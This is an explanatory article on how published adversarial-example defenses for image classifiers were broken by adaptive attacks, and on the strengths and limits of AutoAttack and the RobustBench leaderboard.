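### Thirteen published defenses

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defense papers that included adaptive testing rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether this made the newer claims reliable, they chose thirteen defenses that had appeared at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, and if they expected two defenses to fail for the same reason, they took only one. Twelve of the thirteen protect image classifiers and one detects tampered speech recordings.

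The adaptive attacks broke all thirteen defenses. Accuracy fell well below the original claim for every defense except the speech one, where an attack needed little more distortion than it did without the defense. The thirteen were not a random sample, so this result does not estimate how often published defenses fail. But the list was fixed before there were any results, and every case on it was reported, so the defenses were not chosen because they broke.

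The summary in "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" says that almost all of the thirteen papers it examines had tried adaptive attacks, but its case descriptions report no adaptive analysis in three of them (a Fourier-transform defense, a new training loss and an ensemble called EMPIR). That leaves up to ten papers that tried adaptive attacks without finding one that worked.

In "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses", the researchers followed much the same procedure for each of thirteen defenses. They searched the paper for reasons the defense might still be vulnerable, then read the source code, from which they sometimes learned more than from the theory. They wrote down hypotheses and built a loss on which gradient descent could plausibly succeed. They then chose a method to optimize the loss, ran the attack, and used its failures to revise the loss or the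 method. They also contacted all the defenses' developers. One group did not reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

None of this required new techniques, and the final attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the defense papers. Tramèr and colleagues treat simplicity as a rule that comes before the others, because when a simple attack fails it is easier to find out why. They add a component only after the version without it has failed. Their other advice falls under six themes:

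1. Attack the full defense, or something close to it. The Fourier-transform defense compresses each picture before classifying it, but its authors had tested it only on adversarial examples made without the compression. Including the compression in the attack took little more than rewriting it in a library that computes derivatives. The attack then needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model.
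2. Find the parts that matter. One defense, a generative classifier, combines three networks and four scoring terms. Only one of the terms varied much between classes. PGD on that term alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.
3. Change the objective if that makes the attack easier. The defense with a new training loss gives each class a fixed center and assigns a picture to the class whose center is nearest to the picture's features. Cross-entropy was a poor guide here and left 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Moving the features directly toward each wrong center in turn left less than 0.5%.
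4. Make sure the loss is consistent, meaning that a higher value always reflects a stronger attack on the complete defense.
5. Optimize the loss in more than one way, with enough steps and restarts, as in the attack on Ensemble Diversity.
6. When a defense includes adversarial training, train it against a strong adaptive attack, unlike the weak one used for k-Winners-Take-All.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" argues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses it examined. The themes it identifies across its attacks are not strict requirements, and the paper knowingly ignores the fourth in one successful attack.

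### The Odds are Odd

The clearest case of an attack adapted in the wrong place is the one used to test The Odds are Odd, a 2019 defense by Roth and colleagues that tries to detect and reject adversarial examples. A network's logits are the scores it gives to the classes before it converts them into probabilities. Roth and colleagues assumed that adding random noise would change the logits very little for an ordinary picture but a great deal for an adversarial example.

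Let $\hat y$ be the class the network predicts for picture $x$, let $i$ be any other class, and let $\eta$ be random noise. The defense measures how much of the predicted class's lead over class $i$ disappears, on average, when it adds noise. Tramèr and colleagues split this statistic into two terms:

$$\bar\Delta_{\hat y,i}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[z(x+\eta)_i - z(x+\eta)_{\hat y}\right]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z(x)_{\hat y} - z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

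$z(x)_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The term $s_2$ is the predicted class's lead without noise, so it is large when the network is confident. The term $s_1$ is the average lead with noise, with its sign reversed, so it is large when noise tends to make the network switch to class $i$. The defense rejects the picture if their sum exceeds a threshold for any class $i$. The thresholds are set to give a chosen rate of false alarms on ordinary pictures.

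Some invented numbers show how different attacks do against a threshold of 3:

| Picture | Lead without noise ($s_2$) | Average lead with noise ($-s_1$) | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 8 | 7 | 1 | Accepted |
| PGD | 30 | 18 | 12 | Rejected |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 | Rejected |
| PGD with EOT | 30 | 24 | 6 | Rejected |
| Logits matched to an ordinary picture | 8 | 6 | 2 | Accepted |

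PGD keeps raising the loss even after the image is misclassified. A wrong class therefore ends up scoring far above the others, which makes $s_2$ abnormally large. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Its examples lie just across the decision boundary, so $s_2$ is tiny. A little noise pushes them back, which makes $s_1$ large.

Roth and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about the noise. They combined PGD with EOT so that the adversarial examples would stay adversarial under noise, which lowers $s_1$. But they adapted only the gradient, not the objective. The attack still maximized the usual loss, which raises $s_2$, so many of its examples remained easy to detect.

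To get past the detector, an adversarial example needs about the same confidence and the same resistance to noise as an ordinary picture. Tramèr and colleagues got most of the way there by copying an ordinary picture's logits. For each picture they chose an unmodified picture $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimize

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

where $x'$ is the perturbed picture. If the two sets of logits are equal, the network gives $x'$ the wrong class, and $s_2$ has exactly the value it has for a real member of that class. Roth and colleagues had claimed a 71.4% detection rate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$. Logit matching always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples when it used one source of noise. A more expensive version with ten sources caught just 10%, because with ten tests per picture it had to loosen each threshold to avoid extra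 false alarms.

The matching loss still did not account for $s_1$. Adding EOT to it reduced detection to 0%, below the detector's false-alarm rate on real photographs. Hosseini and colleagues had independently published a very similar attack in 2019, so the result does not depend on one team's implementation.

The same idea broke the generative classifier and its detector. On CIFAR-10, that defense works on features from an intermediate layer of a standard network. Matching those features to the features of a picture from another class fooled the classifier and detector together every time. Any detector computes nearly the same result from the matched features as from those of a real picture. But the method needs a network whose internal values are easy to steer, and earlier work had found that adversarially trained networks are hard to steer this way. Tramèr and colleagues left open how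 well the noise test would work on top of such a network.

### Consistent losses

The PGD attack on The Odds are Odd failed even though its gradients were sound and its loss increased as intended, so gradient masking was not the cause. An attack with an inconsistent loss may fail even with a perfect optimizer, because the highest value of the loss does not correspond to a failure of the complete defense.

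EMPIR, for example, runs three networks with different numerical precision and takes a majority vote. Suppose there are two classes, and the networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0. The average is about 0.37, so an attack on the averaged probabilities appears to have succeeded. But two of the three networks still vote for the correct class, so the ensemble does too.

Tramèr and colleagues knew this loss was inconsistent but used it as a first try. It reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, so they saw no need to build a better one. An inconsistent loss can evidently do well if the images that raise it also tend to fool the defense. The successes count as long as the ensemble's actual majority vote is wrong. If the attack had left accuracy at 60%, though, nobody could have said whether the ensemble was robust or the loss was wrong.

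### A defense with dummy classes

*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defense, DUCAT, that shows how large the error from an inconsistent loss can be. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures. Wang and colleagues think this is because it forces the network to put a picture and its adversarial version in the same class even when the two look very different to the network. DUCAT gives each real class a dummy partner, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of 10. If the network predicts a dummy class, a final step outside the network changes the answer to the real partner, so a picture of a deer classified as "dummy deer" counts as correct.

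DUCAT can be added to several existing kinds of adversarial training, usually for the last 25 or 30 of 130 epochs. The training target is 75% the real class and 25% its dummy for a clean image, and entirely the dummy for an adversarial version. Adding DUCAT to standard adversarial training with PGD raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%. Gains this large in both would be remarkable, since most methods improve one but worsen the other.

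The difficulty is that an ordinary attack tries to move a picture out of its real class, and the network has learned to send such pictures to the dummy partner. Take a network with three real classes and a picture whose correct class is 1. The real logits are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3, and the dummy logits are 2.6, 0.1 and 0.2. The ordinary margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest of all the others:

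$$2.0 - 2.6 = -0.6$$

A negative margin normally means that the attack has succeeded. But the 2.6 belongs to dummy class 1, which the final step turns back into class 1, so the answer is still right. The correct margin treats the real class and its dummy as one:

$$m = \max(z_y, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\,y+K\}} z_i = 2.6 - 1.5 = +1.1$$

$K$ is the number of real classes, and $y+K$ is the dummy partner of class $y$. The attack must overcome a lead of 1.1 to break the defense.

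Continuing the ordinary attack can leave the attacker further from success. If it raises the dummy logit from 2.6 to 3.6, the ordinary margin falls from −0.6 to −1.6, which counts as progress under the ordinary attack, but the correct margin rises from 1.1 to 2.1. A better optimizer would only raise the dummy logit further.

In March 2026, a preprint introduced an attack built for this defense, the Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack, or DAWA. It raises the cross-entropy (CE) for the real class and the dummy class together:

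$$L = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(z, y) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(z, y+K), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ puts more emphasis on whichever of the two has the higher logit. In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.23 when $c$ is about 2, the value that worked best on one of the CIFAR-10 models, so 77% of the weight goes to the dummy. A very large $c$ would put all the weight on the one with the higher logit, but that worked less well. DAWA also rescales the logits by the gap between the two highest before it computes the loss. The loss is not perfectly consistent because it is still built from cross-entropy, but the attack checks the correct margin at every step and stops only when that margin is negative.

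The basic version takes 100 steps. A longer version takes 1,000 and targets particular wrong classes and their dummies. The table gives accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 8/255 for DUCAT with three kinds of adversarial training: standard (PGD-AT), a variant that treats misclassified pictures differently (MART), and one that encourages similar predictions for differently altered copies of a picture (Consistency-AT). The first column of numbers, from Wang and colleagues, is for the same training without DUCAT.

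| Dataset and training | Without DUCAT, AutoAttack | With DUCAT, AutoAttack | With DUCAT, DAWA (100 steps) | With DUCAT, DAWA (1,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 46.74% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 47.72% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | 25.02% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00% | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
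| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 25.39% | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

In all six cases, adding DUCAT seemed to help under AutoAttack, but under DAWA the network did worse than one trained the same way without DUCAT. On the first CIFAR-10 model, DAWA passed AutoAttack's result after three steps, whereas AutoAttack takes about 4,900. AutoAttack's extra steps were of little use because its objective was wrong. On CIFAR-100, DUCAT raised the AutoAttack score of standard adversarial training by only 0.18 points, so the score didn't look inflated, but the true figure was at least 14.65 points lower.

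MART lost the least accuracy, about 10 points on each dataset, possibly because its dummy classes caught fewer of the attacked pictures. On CIFAR-10, a margin-based attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner, which can end up raising the dummy logit as in the example above, left the PGD-AT model with 73.03% accuracy, while PGD left it with 62.71%. The two attacks were about equally effective against the MART model, leaving it with 58.23% and 57.81%.

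These numbers need some caution. The DAWA columns above come from the preprint's results table, but one of its figures gives different values. The table's clean, PGD and AutoAttack values also match the averages over three training runs in Wang and colleagues to the last decimal, so they were probably copied from there. If so, the drop compares averages over three networks with DAWA results that may come from different networks. Variation between training runs is unlikely to explain gaps of 10 to 29 points, but the second decimal means little. No independent replication or reply from Wang and colleagues appears to be public. Publishing the adversarial examples would largely settle whether the DAWA results are correct.

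Wang and colleagues also support the preprint's case against the original AutoAttack figures by explaining why the attack missed the final step. They argue that white-box knowledge covers the architecture, weights, gradients and training data, but not the mapping from dummy to real classes, which runs outside the network and could pair the classes in any order. This argument is weak because the mapping is part of what turns a picture into an answer, and under Kerckhoffs' principle the attacker knows it. The mapping would also be hard to keep secret. Wang and colleagues accept that an attacker could infer it from repeated queries. Their training target for a clean picture is 75% its real class and 25% the dummy partner, so on many clean pictures the second-highest output should reveal the pair.

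The DUCAT paper also calls AutoAttack's four components "advanced adaptive attacks". AutoAttack adjusts its step size as it runs, but Croce and Hein published it four years before DUCAT, so they did not design it for dummy classes.

DUCAT's evaluation included one attack designed with the dummy classes in mind. It picked a random wrong class, real or dummy, and ran 10 steps of PGD toward it. On the standard CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 70.23% with real targets and 70.77% with dummy ones, compared with 65.10% under untargeted PGD, and the paper concluded that targeted attacks were less dangerous. But the random-target attack was also weak on the network without DUCAT, where accuracy was 73.02%, compared with 51.81% under untargeted PGD. A randomly chosen class is usually not the easiest one to reach. Trying all nine wrong classes on every picture, as Tramèr and colleagues had done with the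 error-correcting ensemble, would have been a much better test of targeted attacks.

### Skill and comparability

If every defense faces a different attack, the results depend partly on who attacked it and for how long. In one example from the 2020 study, the paper introducing a speech defense had described nearly the right attack, yet the attack sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change the recording, which should be impossible. Tramèr and colleagues implemented the attack from that description and reached the opposite conclusion about the defense. Their version worked every time, with a median change only slightly larger than an undefended system required (46 against 41, on a scale of 65,536). They suspected a mistake in the original implementation but could not check, because its code was not public.

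The effort put into each attack also varied within the study. Against Mixup Inference, which blends each picture with others before classifying it, Tramèr and colleagues stopped once accuracy had fallen to 43.9% because the attack took a lot of computation, and they thought more repetitions would lower the figure. They stopped at 1.5% against EMPIR. They aimed to show that the original evaluations were inadequate, not to find each defense's true robust accuracy, so ranking the thirteen defenses by their remaining accuracy would be a mistake.

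The objection is therefore right about rankings, but it is not a reason to avoid bespoke attacks, because a tester can add one to the standard attacks and use the worst result for each image.

Running the same attack on every defense does not make the comparison fair. AutoAttack put the first DUCAT model 11.87 points above its baseline on CIFAR-10, while DAWA's result for the same model is 17.22 points below that baseline. The second comparison is also uneven, because DAWA was designed for DUCAT's kind of defense and not for the baseline. But DAWA's main change was to account for the dummy classes, which the baseline doesn't have, so there is no similar reason to think AutoAttack missed a weakness in the baseline.

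Sometimes a tester can use a common attack and still account for the whole defense. For DUCAT, it would be enough to add a last layer that gives each class the higher of its two logits. The resulting ten-class network would give the same answers as the complete defense, and AutoAttack could run on it unchanged. This might be somewhat weaker than DAWA, which worked better when it targeted both logits, but it would use the same attack on both networks without ignoring half of the defense. An existing attack also worked on the Fourier-transform defense once it included the whole computation. A detector like the one in The Odds are Odd is harder to attack this way, because success requires both a wrong class and a normal-looking statistic, and the tester has to devise a loss that covers both.

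Skill matters most when an adaptive attack fails, because the failure is only as informative as the reasoning behind the attack, and defense papers seldom describe that reasoning. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier attack papers contributed to this problem by presenting only the final, successful attack without explaining how it was found. They therefore published their hypotheses and failed attempts alongside their code. Defense papers that report a failed adaptive attack could do the same, so that readers can check whether the attack included every part of the defense and what its loss measured.

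## Fixed attack ensembles and public leaderboards

Tramèr and colleagues designed custom attacks for thirteen defenses. Nobody could do this for every published defense, because each custom attack takes an expert's time and Croce and colleagues put the number of papers on adversarial examples at more than 3,000. The alternative is to run the same attacks on every network. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, and the RobustBench leaderboard lists the scores.

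Croce and Hein wanted a test that does not depend on the tester's choices. Anyone who runs PGD has to choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and the best choice differs from network to network. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines could get their evaluations wrong. AutoAttack therefore combines four attacks whose settings stay the same for every network and dataset.

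### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD uses the same step size regardless of how the loss changes. Auto-PGD starts with large steps to explore the permitted set and shortens them when progress stalls. The initial step is $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the range in which a pixel value may move, so a budget of 8 brightness levels gives an initial step of 16 levels. Each update also includes momentum, combining 75% of the ordinary PGD step with 25% of the previous move.

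The attack reviews its step size at preset checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack kept its step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

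After halving, it goes back to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there.

If the loss rises on 15 of the first 22 steps (68%), the attack fails the 75% test and the step size shrinks from 16 levels to 8. If the loss then rises on 16 of the next 19 steps (84%) and reaches a new high, the step size stays at 8. The check for a new high catches cycles. An attack could repeatedly gain a little on three steps and lose it all on the fourth, and it would still pass the 75% test.

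Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness. Every attack had the same number of steps. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD outperformed the best of the six on 32 networks. Most of the networks where it did worse had masked gradients, and on those PGD did best with a fixed step of $2\varepsilon$. Steps that large make PGD close to a random search, which suits a network whose gradients are useless.

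### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Croce and Hein also set out to fix a second weakness of PGD, its use of the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of this loss with respect to the correct class's logit is $p_y - 1$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class, and its gradient with respect to any other logit is that class's probability. When $p_y$ is close to 1, all of these gradients are close to zero. Multiplying all the logits by the same number greater than 1 raises the network's confidence without changing its predictions.

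If a network gives an image a logit of 10 for the correct class and 6 and 4 for two others, the correct class has a probability of 0.98. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to its logit is then about −0.02, which is small but usable. Multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change how the network classifies any image, but it reduces the runner-up's probability to about $e^{-400}$, or $10^{-174}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed probabilities become exactly 1, 0 and 0, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

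Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes the scale:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the correct class's logit and $r$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes, so the numerator is negative while the correct class leads. The denominator is the gap between the highest logit, $z_{(1)}$, and the third-highest, $z_{(3)}$. For logits of 10, 6 and 4, the loss is $-4/6$, or −0.67. If the runner-up rises from 6 to 9, the loss rises to −0.17. Multiplying all three original logits by 100 gives $-400/600$, which leaves the loss unchanged. DLR stays between −1 and 0 while the answer is right and becomes positive only when the answer is wrong.

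A 2019 defense called Controlling Neural Level Sets has this scale problem. Its logits are so large that nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient is zero. On CIFAR-10, the network classifies 81.30% of clean images correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced this accuracy to 79.67% at a budget of 0.031, while Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR reduced it to 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant also made ordinary PGD with cross-entropy far more effective.

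The plain margin, which is the numerator alone, avoids the underflow in this example but still depends on the scale of the logits. In Croce and Hein's tests, it did up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual networks and never more than 5 points better.

Across the 43 networks, accuracy under Auto-PGD averaged 54.00% with the cross-entropy loss and 48.53% with the DLR loss. Under the fixed-step version of PGD that most often performed best, it averaged 54.84% and 50.47%, respectively. Changing the loss therefore lowered accuracy more than adjusting the step size did.

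### FAB and Square Attack

The two versions of Auto-PGD search for any adversarial example within the budget. FAB (fast adaptive boundary attack) searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and the tester checks whether that change fits the budget. Near the current image, FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat. If the correct class leads by 4 and the gradient of that lead has length 8, the boundary should be at an $\ell_2$ distance of about $4/8 = 0.5$. FAB moves toward it, recalculates from the new point and repeats. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives the same distance, $400/800 = 0.5$, so FAB is also insensitive to scale. On the level-sets network it left 40.73% accuracy, slightly less than DLR did.

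Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes a random square patch of the image, queries the network for its scores, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. The search is crude and on most networks finds fewer adversarial examples than the white-box attacks, but gradient masking doesn't affect it.

AutoAttack runs the four attacks one after another, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly. The last column of the table shows how badly each attack can fail. It gives the largest gap, across 46 of the models that Croce and Hein tested, between a model's accuracy under that attack and its accuracy under the best single attack for that model.

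| Attack | Settings | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 100 steps | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 100 steps toward each of nine wrong classes | Under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 100 steps toward each of nine wrong classes | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 70 points |

The targeted DLR attack is the most reliable of the four. Its worst case was the k-Winners-Take-All network, whose output jumps as the image changes, where it reduced accuracy only to 32.34%. On the same network, FAB, which relies on a linear approximation of the decision boundary, found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

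### The first re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published or submitted defense papers, and a modified version on some randomized models. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, the accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than in the original evaluation, which had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

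The results also changed the ranking of the defenses. The table shows the four CIFAR-10 models with the highest reported accuracy at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and, for comparison, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

| Defense | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation Training | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral Adversarial Training (second network) | 66.9% | 26.93% |
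| Adversarial training with extra unlabeled pictures | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Feature Scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.04% |

Of the 25 models tested at this budget, sixteen had reported better results than Mądry and colleagues, but seven of those sixteen did worse than Mądry and colleagues' model under AutoAttack. The published figures would have misled someone choosing a method to build on in early 2020. AutoAttack was enough to correct them, even though it requires no knowledge of the defenses.

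The comparison leaves out papers whose authors did not reply or could not supply a model or code. Some of the original figures came from only part of the test set, so small differences between the two columns don't mean much. The differences of 24 to 40 points are far too large to result from using part of the test set.

### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench grew out of this re-evaluation. Its maintainers admit a defense only if AutoAttack has a reasonable chance of testing it properly, which in their view requires three things of the classifier:

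1. Its gradients with respect to the picture are generally not zero. A rounding filter breaks this rule. BPDA can deal with such a filter, but the tester has to choose a suitable substitute for each defense, which is hard to standardize.
2. It makes no random choices. A randomized classifier can give different answers to the same picture, so even the definition of robust accuracy has to change.
3. It does not run an optimization while classifying. Defense-GAN, which searches for a similar generated picture, breaks this rule. Computing gradients through such a search is difficult or very expensive.

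Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard. They preferred reliable scores for some defenses to unreliable scores for all, and they say they will relax the rules if someone finds a standard test for the kinds of defenses now excluded.

A new entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, which its developers may share with the maintainers privately. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a defense based on its developers' own AutoAttack run, but they mark the entry as unverified. The independent check matters because the defenses' own developers did most of the original evaluations in the previous table.

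The k-Winners-Take-All network met the leaderboard's rules well enough to be accepted, but AutoAttack overstated its accuracy by at least 11 points. The maintainers responded by adding an automatic warning that the result may be unreliable. The warning appears if Square Attack breaks more than an additional 0.2% of the test pictures after the white-box attacks have finished, which is more than 20 of the 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set. Square Attack is a black-box search and has less information than a white-box one, so when it finds many examples that the gradient attacks missed, the gradients are probably at fault.

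### The second column

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table has 99 rows in a copy from April 2026, including one for an ordinary network without a defense. Each row gives the model's accuracy under AutoAttack and, in a separate column, its best known robust accuracy, which determines the ranking. "Best known" means the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced, since each attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy and the lowest bound is the most informative.

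The top entry scores 73.71% in both columns at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$, and 93.68% on clean images. It is a very large network, adversarially trained with 300 million synthetic images. No entry is more recent than 2024, and the maintainers' documentation from May 2026 lists the same leaders. Defenses from 2025 and 2026 may not have been submitted, so 73.71% may not be the best result achieved so far.

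The two columns differ in 16 rows. In eleven of them the gap is 0.01 to 0.13 points, and the lower figure comes from the defense's own developers, who had run an additional targeted attack, MultiTargeted. All eleven are adversarially trained networks with no unusual parts. A twelfth entry, an ensemble, loses 0.37 points. The other four lose between 2.18 and 11.10 points, and each has an added component that interferes with gradients. Two use MeanSparse, one uses a neural differential equation, and one uses k-Winners-Take-All.

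This pattern suggests that AutoAttack is close to the best available attack on ordinary adversarially trained networks and much less dependable on anything else. The 83 rows where the columns agree are harder to interpret because the table does not record failed attempts. A serious adaptive attack may have failed to improve on AutoAttack, or nobody may have tried one.

### MeanSparse

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, start from the idea that small variations around a feature's average value carry little information about the class but give an attacker room to work. They insert an operator before each activation function of an adversarially trained network. For every channel (one type of feature in a layer), it uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the training set:

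$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a channel has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and $\alpha$ is 0.25, every value from 0.1 to 0.3 becomes 0.2. Values outside that range stay the same, as do the weights. Collecting the statistics on CIFAR-10 takes less than two minutes.

Inside the flattened range, the operator's derivative is zero. If a channel's values followed a normal distribution, about a fifth of them would fall in that range at $\alpha = 0.25$. Amini and colleagues add the operator after training because its zero derivative would remove much of the training signal if it were there from the start. An attacker loses the same part of the signal. The gradient of the whole network is still not zero, because other values pass through, so MeanSparse complies with RobustBench's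 first rule.

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse set records on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Running Auto-PGD with BPDA, which sends a gradient through the flattened range as well, reversed all three gains that RobustBench lists for the two datasets:

| Dataset and base network | Base, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, Auto-PGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
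| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In the $\ell_2$ table for CIFAR-10, where Amini and colleagues claimed a rise from 84.97% to 87.28%, Croce and colleagues rank the MeanSparse network second, behind its base network. These results leave no evidence that MeanSparse makes a network more robust. They do not prove that it makes a network less robust, because all the figures are upper bounds and a stronger attack might lower those of the base networks too.

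Amini and colleagues say that MeanSparse masks gradients. They argue that the gain is still real because it also appears under black-box attacks, and because their own adaptive attack, which had the operator's locations and statistics, reduced accuracy only slightly. The black-box argument is weak because a flat region also gives a score-based search less information. The BPDA results contradict the argument from the adaptive attack.

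They also chose $\alpha$ by trying a range of values and looking for the one that gave the best robustness while keeping clean accuracy nearly unchanged. The robustness figures they report for this comparison come from Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. On the RaWideResNet, accuracy under that attack rose from 73.87% without the operator to 74.74% at $\alpha = 0.25$ and fell to 72.37% at 0.50. Tuning a defense against one of AutoAttack's components favors, even if unintentionally, settings that hinder that component, whether or not they remove adversarial examples.

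The absence of a warning on RobustBench is weak evidence that a score is reliable. RobustBench does not flag either MeanSparse network on CIFAR-10 as potentially unreliable, even though BPDA lowered one of their scores by more than 3 points. Square Attack evidently found too few extra adversarial examples to trigger the warning. About a third of the rows, mostly older entries, have "unknown" in place of a flag.

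### A neural-ODE defense

Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried to make perturbations die out inside the network. An ordinary differential equation (ODE) describes how a quantity changes over time. In this defense, a network first turns the picture into a list of features $z(0)$. The features then evolve for a time $T$ according to

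$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(z)$$

where $f$ is a small trained network, and a final layer classifies the result $z(T)$. Training pushes $f$ to place the features of each class near a stable equilibrium, a point to which nearby points return. In the simplest case, where $f(z) = -(z - z^*)$ for an equilibrium $z^*$, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of $e^{-T}$. With $T = 5$, a displacement of 1 becomes 0.007.

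But the same contraction also shrinks the gradient, multiplying it by $e^{-T}$ as it passes back through this block, so the defense can weaken the attacker's signal without removing the adversarial example. Stability also doesn't help if the perturbation has already moved the features close to another class's equilibrium, because the block then draws them toward the wrong answer.

Some results in the 2021 paper should have raised suspicion. On CIFAR-100, at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a network without the ODE block to 0.00%. Kang and colleagues reported 79.10% with the block, only 9 points below clean accuracy. Nearly all of this gain appeared as $T$ went from 6 to 8. Accuracy under AutoAttack jumped from 4.33% to 78.80%, while clean accuracy stayed at 88%. One would expect such a sudden change if the gradients had stopped being useful.

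Kang and colleagues also added the block to a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. On the original network, the best white-box component of AutoAttack left 53.70% accuracy at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$, and Square Attack left 59.12%. With the block, Square Attack was the stronger of the two, leaving 62.21% compared with 64.15% for the best white-box component. In another CIFAR-10 test, white-box PGD left 55.59%, but examples made on a separate network without an ODE left 34%. Kang and colleagues mention gradient masking as a possible explanation for that last result.

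The RobustBench entry puts the ODE block on top of an adversarially trained network that scores 66.56% by itself. The combined model scores 71.28% against AutoAttack, which would rank it fourth in the April 2026 table, but examples transferred from the base network lowered its score to 64.20%, so it ranks sixteenth. This transfer attack resembles BPDA with the identity function, except that it skips the ODE block in the forward pass as well as the backward pass. RobustBench appears to flag this entry, so the warning worked in this case.

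### Arguments for and against a fixed suite

The shortcomings of earlier benchmarks are the best argument for a fixed attack suite. The website RobustML listed claims about defenses and relied on outside researchers to submit attacks, but according to Croce and colleagues, too few did to keep the site up to date. Another benchmark, DEEPSEC, averaged results over attacks, which overstates robustness. AutoAttack takes little enough compute to run on every entry, and it gives developers little room to pick a weak attack. Two laboratories that use it to test the same network also get nearly the same result.

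Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test that any new defense should face, not as a sufficient one. On that reading, a low score is enough to show that a defense is not robust, but a high score shows only that it deserves closer study.

A public suite is also fixed, so developers can run AutoAttack repeatedly while they adjust a defense, and they will tend to keep the changes that raise the score. DUCAT, the defense with dummy classes, complies with all three of RobustBench's rules, yet its accuracy was up to 29 points lower under an attack built for it than under AutoAttack. The rules screen out defenses that hinder an attack's search for adversarial examples, but they don't address cases where the attack optimizes the wrong loss.

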